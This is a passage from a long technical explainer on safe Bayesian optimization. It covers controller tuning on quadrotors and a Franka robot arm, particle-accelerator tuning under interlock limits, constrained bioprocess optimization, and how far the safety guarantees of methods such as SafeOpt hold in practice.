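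On the engine recordings, their more flexible joint model seemed overconfident about safety at first, and its errors decreased only after 100 tests. On a real test bench, those early tests would have been the most likely to cause damage. The researchers suspect the model had too many adjustable parameters for the amount of data.

Developers can reduce the danger by assuming at first that the old and new machines differ greatly, and letting the model lower that estimate only as new readings come in. They can also treat a distant region as a proposed new seed set. An engineer would approve the first test there, run it with the automatic cut-off active, and let the algorithm continue only if the reading agrees with the old machine's data.

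## Drones and robot arms: tuning controllers on hardware that can break

Engineers who tune a robot usually want one good setting for its controller rather than a model of the whole operating range. The controller is a program that reads the robot's sensors many times a second and sends commands to the motors. Its parameters, often called gains, are numbers that set how strongly it reacts.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a simple controller on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It calculates a tilt command u from the drone's position x, its target r and its velocity v:

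u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

The gain k₁ sets how hard the drone steers towards the target, and k₂ sets how strongly it brakes. Both have to be negative so that the command counteracts the error. With a positive k₁, the drone would accelerate away from its target and crash. Gains that are too negative also make the flight unstable.

This drone, a commercial Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, passes the tilt command to a second controller on board, whose workings the manufacturer keeps secret. The system also has unknown time delays. Engineers therefore lack the accurate model they would need to calculate the best gains. A simulation that leaves out these details can provide a starting point, but not the final gains. The team measured how performance depended on the gains, and the result resembled the curve that standard control theory predicts but did not match it.

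### Thirty flights with two gains

In each flight, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The score penalized distance from the target, speed, tilt and control effort. The team set the safety threshold within 5 percent of the starting controller's score because they reasoned that an unstable controller would score far worse. They could not set it exactly at the starting score, because the starting controller would then have had no safety margin and the search could not have expanded.

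Each gain could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which gave a grid of 10,000 combinations. The researchers deliberately included positive values that were certain to cause a crash. The search began at −0.4 for both gains, a stable but poor controller. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would have first chosen 0.1 for both, where the model was most uncertain, and made the drone unstable.

The team used SafeOpt without its Lipschitz rule and assumed that performance could change greatly when a gain changed by 0.05 to 0.1. Under their kernel, the scores of two settings have a correlation of 0.48 if the settings are 0.05 apart and 0.14 if they are 0.1 apart. A good flight is therefore weak evidence of how distant gains will perform. The first tests stayed close to the starting point, later ones spread out across the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best setting.

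After 30 flights, the drone moved to its target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight curves but don't give a percentage. No flight fell below the threshold. If the flights had been independent, zero violations in 30 flights would rule out violation rates above about 9.5 percent.

### Several safety constraints at once

A second set of experiments did include a crash. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021), the same team tuned a controller that commands an acceleration of

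(r − x)/τ² + 2ζ(vᵣ − v)/τ

where vᵣ is the target's velocity, τ is a time constant and ζ sets the damping. A smaller τ makes the drone react more strongly. Reducing it from 0.9, the starting value, to 0.3 multiplies the response to a position error by nine.

This time the score measured only how far the drone was from its intended position. When the team used that score as the only safety constraint, the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Time constants that low make the controller react strongly, which amplifies small measurement errors, and the drone crashed badly, which ended the experiment. The score had not indicated the danger, because faster movement raised it and control effort did not affect it. It also dropped abruptly at the crash, whereas a Gaussian process with this kind of kernel assumes gradual change.

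The team's extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, separates safety from performance. Each safety quantity has its own constraint, gᵢ(x) ≥ 0, and its own confidence bounds. A setting enters the safe set only if every constraint's lower bound is at least zero. The algorithm then tests whichever possible maximizer or expander has the widest confidence interval for performance or any constraint. Because these functions have different units, engineers first rescale the intervals.

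For the drone, the team added a limit on how fast it could rotate:

g₂ = 0.5 − highest rotation speed in radians per second

Fast rotation is a sign that the drone is oscillating around its target. The drone can hardly complete the one-metre move at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the margin g₂ was usually below 0.1. The assumed measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the margin. If readings at one setting averaged exactly 0.1, the model would need five of them to certify that setting from those readings alone.

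With the second constraint in place, the search stopped before it reached the dangerous time constants. It moved towards stronger damping instead, which allowed a slightly smaller τ without excessive rotation. But an engineer had to specify that rotation speed was the quantity to watch, because the algorithm could not have discovered this by itself.

Each additional constraint is also another chance of error. The theorem for SafeOpt-MC covers all constraints and all tests together, but it requires wider bounds than the two standard deviations the team used. With two standard deviations, the risk of a violation under the model is 2.3 percent for a test at the edge of one constraint and can be as high as 4.6 percent at the edge of two.

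### When the conditions change

Gains that are safe at one flight speed may be dangerous at another. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat speed as a context, a condition that affects the outcome but that the algorithm does not choose. Battery level and weather are other examples. The Gaussian process includes the context as an extra input, so flights at one speed also provide information about similar speeds.

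In their test, the drone had to follow a point moving around a circle with a one-metre radius. Its typical distance from the point could not exceed 0.2 metres, and the limit on rotation still applied. To stay on a circle of that size, a drone has to lean about 6 degrees at 1 metre per second and about 18 degrees at 1.8 metres per second.

The team first tuned the controller at 1 metre per second, then repeatedly raised the speed to the highest value at which the model could certify at least one setting. They reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best setting only just met the distance limit. The best time constant was small at low speed and larger at high speed, where aggressive gains had become unsafe.

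The safety theorem assumes that the algorithm has at least one known safe setting for every context that occurs. The researchers could ensure this because they controlled the speed. They could not control the weather, and in unfamiliar conditions the algorithm has to stop and request expert input, which is difficult in mid-flight.

Some conditions cannot be measured directly. Baumann and Schön (*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, 2024) balanced a Furuta pendulum that carried different weights. A camera photographed the weight, but a picture does not always show how heavy an object is. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each known weight from the picture and calculates how far off that estimate could be. If the uncertainty is too large, it runs a controller known to be safe and compares the pendulum's motion with earlier recordings for each weight to identify the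 weight. The result becomes a new training example for the picture classifier.

This method requires a starting controller that is safe with every weight. For a mobile robot on unknown ground, Baumann and Schön suggest a controller that barely moves the robot, but there is no equally easy choice for a drone that must stay in the air.

### Interrupting a test before the limit

In all these experiments, the algorithm decided before each test whether a setting was safe, then waited for the result. With a robot, engineers can also change the controller during the test, because a computer can replace it within a hundredth of a second. They would have no such option with a drug like TGN1412, since nobody can withdraw a dose from a volunteer's blood.

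Switching a robot off does not always keep it safe, because a drone with stopped motors falls and a heavy arm may keep moving towards a wall. The robot needs a backup controller that can keep it safe whatever its current position and speed. The backup also has to take over before the limit is crossed, unlike the cut-off in the fuel system experiment, which acted only after a violation.

An algorithm with such a backup can try settings that it cannot certify as safe in advance, so it can reach a separate safe region that SafeOpt would never find. GoSafe, published in 2021, was the first algorithm of this kind for tuning controllers without a model of the robot. It learned which settings were safe from which states by deliberately exploring combinations of the two on a grid. A robot arm with three gains and six state variables (the position and velocity of its hand in three dimensions) has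 a billion combinations, even with only ten values for each. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than three state variables are already a challenge for GoSafe.

Their own algorithm, GoSafeOpt, collects the backups as a by-product of ordinary safe tests. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm explores the safe set in the same way as SafeOpt. It records every state the robot passes through, together with the setting in use. If a run was safe, its setting is a valid backup from each of those states, since the rest of that run was safe too.
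2. When this local search has finished, or after a fixed number of tests, the algorithm picks the setting outside the safe set whose safety is most uncertain.
3. The robot starts a run with that setting. At each check, the computer looks for a backup that satisfies ℓ ≥ L(d + Ξ) for every constraint. Here ℓ is the lower bound on the backup's safety value, d is the distance between the robot's present state and a state recorded for that backup, L limits how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement.
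4. If no backup satisfies the condition, the computer switches to the one with the largest remaining margin, ℓ − L·d. It marks the tested setting as failed.
5. If the run ends without a switch, the setting joins the safe set and a new local search begins around it. Backups learned there may make earlier failures worth another try, so the algorithm checks them again.

Suppose a robot's hand moves near a wall, and a recorded controller is guaranteed to keep it at least 5 cm inside the limit. Ignore velocity, and let L = 1 and Ξ = 1 cm. The new setting may then take the hand up to 4 cm from the recorded path. If the hand is 3.8 cm away at one check, the run continues. It can be at most 4.8 cm away by the next check, so switching to the backup then still guarantees a margin of 0.2 cm. If the computer checked only a tenth as often, Ξ would be about 10 cm and the backup would take over at the start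 of every run.

### What a safe interruption requires

Like SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt needs a safe starting setting and known limits on how fast performance and safety can change. It also needs frequent measurements of the robot's state and a reliable value for Ξ, which Sukhija and colleagues say can be difficult to estimate. They suggest estimating it cautiously from a simulator or from controlled runs with the starting controller. Noisy measurements require an extra margin.

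The recorded state must contain everything that affects what happens next. Otherwise, a backup that once worked from that state might later fail from it. For instance, if a motor has heated up in the meantime, the same position and velocity no longer guarantee the same motion. The basic method also assumes that every run starts from the same state.

Finally, the safety constraint has to concern the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, rather than a total that accumulates. A robot may use most of an allowed total before the switch and exceed it afterwards, even if each part of the run would have been acceptable alone. A drug that builds up in the body would pose the same problem, even if doctors had a perfect antidote for future doses.

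### Results on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, and on a simulation of it. They compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt in the first of three tasks and with SafeOptSwarm, a variant for more parameters, in the other two.

| Task | Parameters tuned | Runs and tests per run | Unsafe tests with GoSafeOpt | Unsafe tests with SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
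|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: reach a position | 2 | 20 × 200 | About 0.1% | None |
| Simulation: follow a path | 4 | 20 × 200 | None | None |
| Real arm: follow a path near a wall | 3 | 3 × 50 | None | None |

The first task had two separate safe regions, which the researchers confirmed with a grid search that would have been too dangerous on the real arm. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it began and hardly improved on the starting controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid.

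About four of the 4,000 tests in that task were unsafe, and all of them happened during local search, not during the jumps, which look riskier. The confidence bounds were four standard deviations wide, so if the model had been correct, we would expect about 0.1 violations at most. The researchers noticed that the true functions were not smooth, which probably explains the extra violations. SafeOpt had no unsafe tests, but it never entered the second region, so this doesn't show that it is more cautious.

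In the second task, the researchers also ran a constrained Bayesian optimization algorithm, which may violate the limits while it learns. It found controllers about as good as GoSafeOpt's but averaged more than 15 unsafe tests per run, each of which could have caused a collision on a real arm.

For the real arm, the three parameters scaled the manufacturer's gains in three directions, from 0 to 1.2 times the standard value. The search began at 0.6. The arm measured its state 250 times a second, and the computer checked the switching condition 100 times a second. At least once, a new setting steered the arm towards the wall and the backup turned it away.

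GoSafeOpt found a better controller than SafeOptSwarm within the 50 tests. It raised two of the gains to 1.2, and the arm then followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's settings. Since 1.2 was the top of the permitted range, higher gains might have worked even better. The researchers could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so SafeOptSwarm may have been able to reach the same settings with more tests.

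If the 150 tests on the real arm were independent, they would rule out violation rates above about 2 percent. Before these tests, the researchers used a simulator and controlled experiments on the arm to choose the model's length scales and other values. Researchers working with a new robot and no good simulator would start with less knowledge.

The balance between local search and jumps also affects how well the algorithm works. In a small simulated example with two safe regions, five local tests per cycle led to the best setting sooner than ten did. With only one local test for every ten attempted jumps, the search got stuck at a poor setting. Too few local tests leave the algorithm with too few backups, so it interrupts most tests of new settings before they can show whether those settings are safe.

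### What engineers use on real hardware

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used the basic method with no safety constraint or other extension. In many of those 57 studies, the engineers probably limited the search to settings they already trusted, or had hardware that could survive a bad trial.

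Safe exploration is one of the three most popular extensions, along with unknown constraints and contexts. Engineers have applied SafeOpt and its variants to quadrotors, rotating drives, a Furuta pendulum and walking robots. One team used a method based only on a Lipschitz constant to tune a car's steering controller. But 26 of the 110 studies used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, which mainly show that a method works in principle. Outside the laboratory, practice lags well behind the available methods, and few studies combine two extensions.

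Nearly all the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, while researchers working in simulation routinely tune more than 100. Tuning many parameters is especially hard for safe methods that search a grid, as SafeOpt does. With 100 values for each parameter, as on the drone, ten parameters would give 10²⁰ combinations. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that sensible smoothness assumptions are difficult to choose for so many dimensions.

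Engineers mostly avoid this limit by using controllers with few parameters. A standard controller structure already contains much of what engineers know about steering a machine, so tens of experiments can be enough to tune it. A neural network that learns control from scratch typically needs millions of trials. However, tuning can't make the robot better than its controller structure allows. Engineers can also use simulations to find which combinations of parameters matter. Stenger and colleagues cite work on walking robots that reduced a search from 50 parameters to two.

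Motors and joints wear with age, so a setting that tested safe last month may not be safe today. Some algorithms give old data less weight or discard them when the machine's behaviour changes. One research team has combined this approach with safe exploration on a real quadrotor whose dynamics changed over time.

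## Accelerators and laboratory processes: when some violations are affordable

Some robots can switch to a backup controller before they reach a limit. Particle accelerators have a cruder safeguard. When a sensor detects too much heat or stray radiation, an automatic system called an interlock switches off the beam. This usually prevents damage, so the main loss from a violation is beam time. In chemistry and biotechnology, a failed run may waste only some material, but it may also release heat or toxic gas.

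An experimenter who can tolerate a few failures may not need safe Bayesian optimization, which tries to keep every test within the limits. Constrained Bayesian optimization, which requires only an acceptable final answer, may find a good setting with less effort.

### A proton accelerator with 224 limits

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on two large machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, comparing safe Bayesian optimization with search methods that ignore safety limits. One was the High Intensity Proton Accelerator, whose beam carries about 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam heat the equipment and make it radioactive. The team adjusted magnets near the start of the machine to reduce these losses while keeping 224 signals below their limits. If any signal exceeds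 its shutdown limit, the beam stops, and restarting it takes time.

The team converted each signal into a safety value, which in this report's notation is

g = 1 − signal/limit

The safety value is 1 when there is no loss and 0 at the limit. Where possible, the team used the monitor's warning level as the limit instead of the higher level that stops the beam. They recommend a margin of 0.1, which keeps the predicted signal at or below 90 percent of the limit. The Gaussian process had a prior mean of 0 for every safety value, so settings far from any data counted as unsafe.

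Sixteen magnets are too many for a grid search. The team's algorithm, LineBO, first tests settings close to the best one so far and estimates which direction should improve the result most. It then searches along a straight line in that direction, where 300 candidate points are enough. With 16 magnets, one cycle takes 32 local tests and 10 tests along the line. Another version also limits how far each test can move from the current best setting, to 10 percent of the normalized range.

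The first experiments used five magnets and a weak beam, which left more room below the safety limits. Later experiments used 16 magnets at full production current. Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES are standard search methods that ignore safety limits.

| Method | Weak beam, 5 magnets | Full beam, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | Shutdown at test 12 | Not compared |
| LineBO without safety check | Shutdown at test 19 | Not compared |
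| CMA-ES | Warning level exceeded, no shutdown | Shutdown, run ended after 50 tests |
| Safe LineBO, one magnet at a time | No shutdown | Shutdown, run ended after 110 tests |
| Safe LineBO, estimated best direction, limited steps | No shutdown | No shutdown in two runs |

The safe method that failed had no safety margin and used a single model for the worst of the 224 signals. The worst signal can switch abruptly from one monitor to another, producing kinks that a smooth model fits badly. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this made the confidence bounds wrong, although noise in a monitor close to its limit could also have caused the shutdown. The successful method had the same weaknesses in that experiment, so its two clean runs are only modest evidence that its choice of direction made it safer.

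A shutdown also loses information, because the protection system stops the beam before the computer records the reading. The algorithm learns that the setting was unsafe but not by how much.

Small steps saved time. The accelerator's own control loops need to settle after each change before a measurement is useful. An unrestricted version took about 1.5 times as long to finish as the step-limited one.

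### X-ray lasers and colliders

The other machine at the institute, SwissFEL, accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Violations do a different kind of harm here, because stray electrons can gradually demagnetize the permanent magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. An operator might not notice the damage from any single test, so a violation that causes no shutdown may still have done harm.

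Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, had already tuned up to 40 SwissFEL parameters under safety constraints. In the 2022 experiment, the team adjusted target positions for the beam (10 according to the text, 24 according to a figure caption) and combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint. They observed no losses. Three algorithms reached similar pulse intensities, but the intensity often dropped during the search when LineBO could take large steps. Limiting the step size allowed operators to tune the machine while other scientists used the X-rays.

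Engineers at other accelerators rely more on simple limits than on a learned safe set. SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, stops its beam if injected particles cause too much background radiation. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool that tuned three parameters there. The tool searches a small region around the current setting, running 10 initial tests and 30 chosen by the algorithm, then moves the region to the best setting found. It also makes each change in tiny steps. For example, moving the beam's vertical position across a typical range of 0.02 mm takes 14 steps of at most 0.0015 mm.

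The tool raised injection efficiency, the share of injected particles that the ring captures, by up to 32 percent. Kato and Mitsuka estimated that normal fluctuations could explain changes of up to about 8 or 10 percent, depending on the ring. Good settings went out of date within hours, so a safe reading in the morning is only limited evidence that the same setting is safe in the afternoon.

A team at the LANSCE accelerator in the United States also chose an algorithm with a hard step limit. According to *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026), one step could change the phase of an accelerating field by at most 0.05 degrees and its amplitude by at most 0.02 percent. The permitted phase range was 1 degree, so crossing it takes at least 20 steps. Such a limit holds even if the statistical model is wrong, but a small change in the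 setting could still cause a large change in the losses.

Running fewer tests is another way to avoid violations. At TRIUMF in Canada, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) used a computer model of the accelerator to set the magnets that focus the beam, and used Bayesian optimization only to steer it (*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*). They reached a good beam in a quarter to a sixth of the iterations required when using Bayesian optimization for both tasks.

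### Faster tuning of the European XFEL, mostly in simulation

The European XFEL near Hamburg is an X-ray laser that needs extremely precise timing. Lasers and optical fibres carry a timing signal over 3.4 km, and five controllers with two gains each keep the signal stable. In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (2023), Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues aimed to reduce the timing error without ever letting it exceed a threshold.

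Like StageOpt, their algorithm first expands the safe set and then searches inside it. In a simulation of all ten gains, it found the best setting after 296 evaluations, compared with 671 for SafeOpt, when both searched along lines.

The physical test used a much smaller laboratory system, with one laser and one fibre link. The algorithm needed about 80 seconds to match what Nelder–Mead achieved in 400. This shows that the algorithm works well despite noise, but not that it could safely tune the full system.

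A follow-up, *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023), used violations in a simulator to learn where the real limits might be. For every test of the main system, the algorithm ran 15 tests on deliberately inaccurate models of it, where unsafe settings do no damage. In this study, the main system was also a simulation.

### Where the 80 percent reduction comes from

*Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of safe Bayesian optimization with one another on a simulated machine. A 2026 paper on bioprocesses, *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues), describes the result more broadly, crediting safe Bayesian optimization with about 80 percent fewer constraint violations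 in isotope separation.

An isotope separator extracts radioactive atoms from a target and sends them through a beamline that removes unwanted isotopes. One study tuned eight voltages in a simulation of a beamline planned for a Belgian research facility. The only safety reading was whether the beam arrived or hit something on the way. SafeOpt's theory assumes a continuous safety function, so its guarantee does not cover such yes-or-no results.

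Two versions learned from these results directly. The third used a second simulation to estimate how close the beam came to the walls. The algorithm recorded the estimated clearance when the beam arrived and a violation when the beam was lost. If the simulation predicted a collision but the beam arrived, the algorithm used its own earlier prediction instead.

Each version ran 50 times with 80 tests per run. The median number of violations was 2 for the version with the added simulation, and 10 and 11.5 for the two versions without it. The reported 80 percent reduction is the drop from 10 to 2. Even the best version avoided any violations in only 16 percent of its runs.

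In that comparison, the added simulation matched the simulated machine exactly. When the team made the two differ greatly, the median rose to 10 violations, compared with 9.5 and 12 for the other versions. The worst quarter of runs had at least 21 violations with the misleading simulation, compared with at least 15 and 17 for the other versions.

Researchers have since tuned real separators at CERN and in Belgium. *Enhanced performance of automatic tuning in isotope separation*, a December 2025 doctoral thesis, reports that automatic tuning of the beamline took about 30 minutes instead of several hours. Tuning the ion source, which gives the atoms their electric charge, increased the beam current by up to 87 percent. These results measure speed and output, while the 80 percent figure from the earlier simulation measures violations.

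### Weighting the expected gain by the chance of success

Constrained Bayesian optimization uses one model for performance and another for each constraint. Its usual score for a setting x multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the setting is feasible, meaning that it meets the constraint:

score(x) = EI(x) · P(g(x) ≥ h)

The expected improvement, EI, is the average amount by which the result would exceed the best acceptable result so far, f*, with worse results counted as zero. If the model predicts a performance of μ with standard deviation σ,

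EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density. Uncertain settings can score well because a poor result adds nothing to the average, while a good one adds a lot.

Suppose the best acceptable yield of a chemical reaction is 50 percent, and a chemist is considering three new recipes. The safety threshold is 0, and the predicted safety values have a standard deviation of 1.

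| Recipe | Predicted yield and standard deviation | Predicted safety value | Probability of being feasible | Expected improvement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 ± 2 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 58 ± 6 | 0.5 | 69% | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| C | 62 ± 8 | −1.0 | 16% | 12.2 | 1.9 |

Without a constraint, the chemist would test C. Constrained Bayesian optimization picks B, although B has a 31 percent chance of failing. A safe method allows only A if it requires the lower bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, to be at least 0.

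The score gives a failure zero value rather than counting it as a loss. To account for the harm, the chemist can subtract the probability of failure times a penalty c, measured in percentage points of yield. B is then the better choice if c is below about 11.5. The chemist should probably test B if a failed run wastes some cheap solvent, but A is better if it ruins the reactor. If c is above about 1,600, even A is not worth testing, because the expected penalty from its 0.13 percent chance of failure exceeds the expected gain.

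These calculations depend on good probability estimates, which are hardest to get at the start. Far from the data, the model may give every recipe the same 50 percent chance of being safe, as with the engine models, and the weighting then does not distinguish harmless recipes from explosive ones.

### Working with a failure budget

An experimenter may be able to tolerate three failures but not ten. Spreading the permitted failures evenly over the planned tests gives too little protection. With 30 tests and a limit of three failures, a 10 percent risk per test produces three failures on average, but if the tests are independent, the experiment has a 35 percent chance of exceeding the limit. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the risk per test has to be about 4.7 percent.

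The experimenter could instead use a tolerant method until the third failure, then switch to a safe one. The failures then happen early, when the experimenter can still apply what they learn to many later tests. This approach works only if each failure leaves the equipment fit for the next test.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that limits the rate of violations rather than their number. Its guarantee does not depend on how smooth the safety function is, but the user must accept a rate above zero. The method uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts its caution after each result. In a simple version with a target of 10 percent, each violation widens the confidence bounds by 0.45 standard deviations and each safe test narrows them by 0.05. Nine safe tests therefore reverse the widening from one violation,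 and if the width stays within fixed limits, the violation rate settles near 10 percent.

This removes an assumption that engineers often cannot check. However, the method takes increasing risks until a violation occurs, and it treats slight overheating the same as an explosion. It suits experiments where any possible violation would do little harm.

### Cell cultures and automated laboratories

In many bioprocesses, the main constraint is product quality. Stricker and colleagues simulated a two-week culture of hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to make therapeutic proteins. They aimed to maximize the protein concentration while keeping purity above 80 percent, and could vary eight settings, including temperature, acidity and the amounts of nutrients. An impure batch wastes two weeks in the reactor but endangers no one if the laboratory discards it, so a method that tolerates some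 violations makes sense.

Their framework shows an expert the recipes with the best trade-offs among predicted concentration, uncertainty, probability of sufficient purity, and robustness to small errors in the settings, without combining these into a single score. The expert sets minimum values, then chooses from the remaining recipes.

After 10 initial experiments, few promising recipes were likely to be pure enough, so the expert in the example required only a 60 percent probability of exceeding the purity limit. With that requirement, up to two recipes in a batch of five could fail on average. After six rounds, the model had improved and the expert raised the requirement to 90 percent. Only three suitable recipes remained, so the next batch was smaller. A recipe with a predicted purity of 84 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points has a 79 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so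 it would have passed in the first round but not in the later one.

In tests by Stricker and colleagues, their framework beat ordinary Bayesian optimization when a simulated expert knew the true result of every recipe, which no real expert does. They don't claim that it does better in general. A person can also steer the search badly, for example by excluding good recipes because of a mistaken belief. But people can account for dangers missing from the model, such as a recipe that would be hard to cool in a larger reactor.

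The same choice arises when a robot runs the experiments. Stricker and colleagues cite a chemical synthesis study in which the algorithm handled constraints the researchers already knew. Software can check such limits before the robot mixes anything. Unknown limits are harder because the laboratory must either start from safe recipes and expand cautiously, or contain the consequences of a failure. The accelerator experiments are a useful model because their interlock works independently of the algorithm that chooses the settings. A chemistry robot would need a temperature or gas sensor that can stop the reaction regardless of which settings the optimizer chooses. But stopping a pump may not stop a reaction that is already producing its own heat.

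### Whether failures teach the limits faster

A failure shows that a setting is unsafe, so it bounds the search from the unsafe side of the limit. In the first worked example, where the true limit was 1.25, a cautious experimenter needed 10 or 46 safe tests to get within 0.01 of it, depending on the assumed maximum slope.

Now suppose settings x can range from 0 to 3 and safety only gets worse as x increases. An experimenter who can tolerate violations can test the midpoint, 1.5, and then keep halving the interval between the highest safe setting and the lowest unsafe one. After nine tests, four of them unsafe, the limit lies in an interval less than 0.006 wide. This method needs only yes-or-no results and no assumption about the slope. Its advantage is small if the experimenter already has a good estimate of the slope, and large otherwise.

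*Towards Personalized Cold Plasma Treatments Using Safe Explorative Bayesian Optimization* also objects to excessive caution. It argues that methods confined to the interior of a partly known safe region may miss much better settings, and that nobody can tell how much performance they lose. But it also calls methods that permit unsafe tests unacceptable for treatments with cold plasma, an ionized gas cool enough to use on living tissue. It proposes a safe method that values tests for how they might enlarge the safe region, much as SafeOpt does with its expanders.

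Experiments give less support to the idea that more failures mean faster progress. In the isotope simulations, two of the three methods had about five times as many violations as the third. They improved somewhat faster at first because they treated most of the range as safe, but all three reached the target after about 25 tests. On the proton accelerator with a weak beam, the safe methods reduced the losses as far as CMA-ES did, and the step-limited version was the fastest. As with the simulated hovering craft, the experimenter may never need an accurate map of the limits.

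Learning from failures is easiest to justify when the best setting lies close to an unknown limit, each violation still yields a reading, and the equipment recovers quickly. It is harder to justify if a violation destroys the reading, as on the proton accelerator, or causes lasting wear, as in SwissFEL's magnets. The risk also depends on how reliable the shutdown system is. If an interlock fails once in 1,000 violations, ten violations carry a 1 percent risk of uncontrolled damage, compared with 0.2 percent for two.

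The argument no longer applies when one failure could kill someone, release toxic gas beyond the laboratory or destroy irreplaceable equipment. Experimenters can still learn from failures in a simulator, or in a reaction vessel small enough to contain the worst outcome. They would have to treat the results as provisional, because a larger vessel loses heat more slowly relative to its volume, and a mixture that stays cool in a test tube may overheat in a tank.

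## Do the safety guarantees hold in practice?

SafeOpt and many related algorithms have a theorem that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every test will be safe. But the programs researchers run usually differ from the algorithm in the theorem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, identified three problems. Programmers replace the theorem's confidence bounds with narrower ones chosen by rule of thumb. The theorem's bounds depend on a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, and nobody knows how to find that limit for a real machine or patient. And the algorithms search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters.

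### How wide the confidence bounds should be

The original SafeOpt theorem set β, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and each bound, with a formula from 2010:

β = √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ))

B limits the irregularity of the function, γ measures how much the tests can reveal, t is the number of tests and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 472. Researchers later proved that a much smaller value is enough. Bottero and colleagues use this later formula, which gives about 5.2 with the same numbers and R = 1 for the noise, compared with the usual 2 or 3.

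The earlier example, with one reading of 1 at x = 0, a length scale of 1 and a safety threshold of 0, shows how much this choice matters.

| β | Origin | Lower bound at x = 0 | Settings certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rule of thumb | 0.79 | Up to 0.46 |
| 3 | Rule of thumb | 0.69 | Up to 0.31 |
| 5.2 | Later formula | 0.47 | Up to 0.16 |
| 472 | Original formula | −46 | None |

With the original formula, the experimenter would need more than 2,200 readings at x = 0 to confirm that this one setting is safe, and β would keep growing meanwhile. The search would never leave the seed set. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants, apparently including the one in the original paper, had therefore used a rule of thumb instead.

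### What happens with two standard deviations

To test the rule of thumb, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of a single setting and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left the confidence band at one or more settings in an average of 27 percent of data sets. The rate differed so much between functions that the band probably failed almost always for some and almost never for others. Two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of the probability at any one setting, but the safety theorem requires the band to contain the true function at all settings at once.

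A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe test, for example by being safer than predicted. The team therefore also ran 10,000 complete searches on each function, with 20 tests per search. They compared the rule of thumb with two algorithms of their own. Real-β-SafeOpt calculates β from theory, with δ set to 1 percent. It needs a limit on the function's irregularity, and the true irregularity was 10. LoSBO bases safety on a maximum slope instead.

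| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, limit too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct limit (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, limit too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
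| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

(The last column compares the final setting's margin above the safety threshold with the best possible margin.)

With β = 2, about one run in 25 included an unsafe test, but on the worst function more than one in four did. An engineer with a new machine does not know which kind of function it has. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant.

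### A limit that nobody can supply

Real-β-SafeOpt replaces γ, which is hard to calculate, with a quantity that a computer can work out from the tests so far:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here K is the table of kernel values among the tested settings, and λ is the noise variance in the model. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is 4.3 in the example with one reading and at most 8.2 after ten readings.

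The formula worked when the researchers supplied the correct B. None of the million runs was unsafe, although a 1 percent failure rate would have allowed 10,000. However, the bounds were so wide that 30 percent of the searches could not start.

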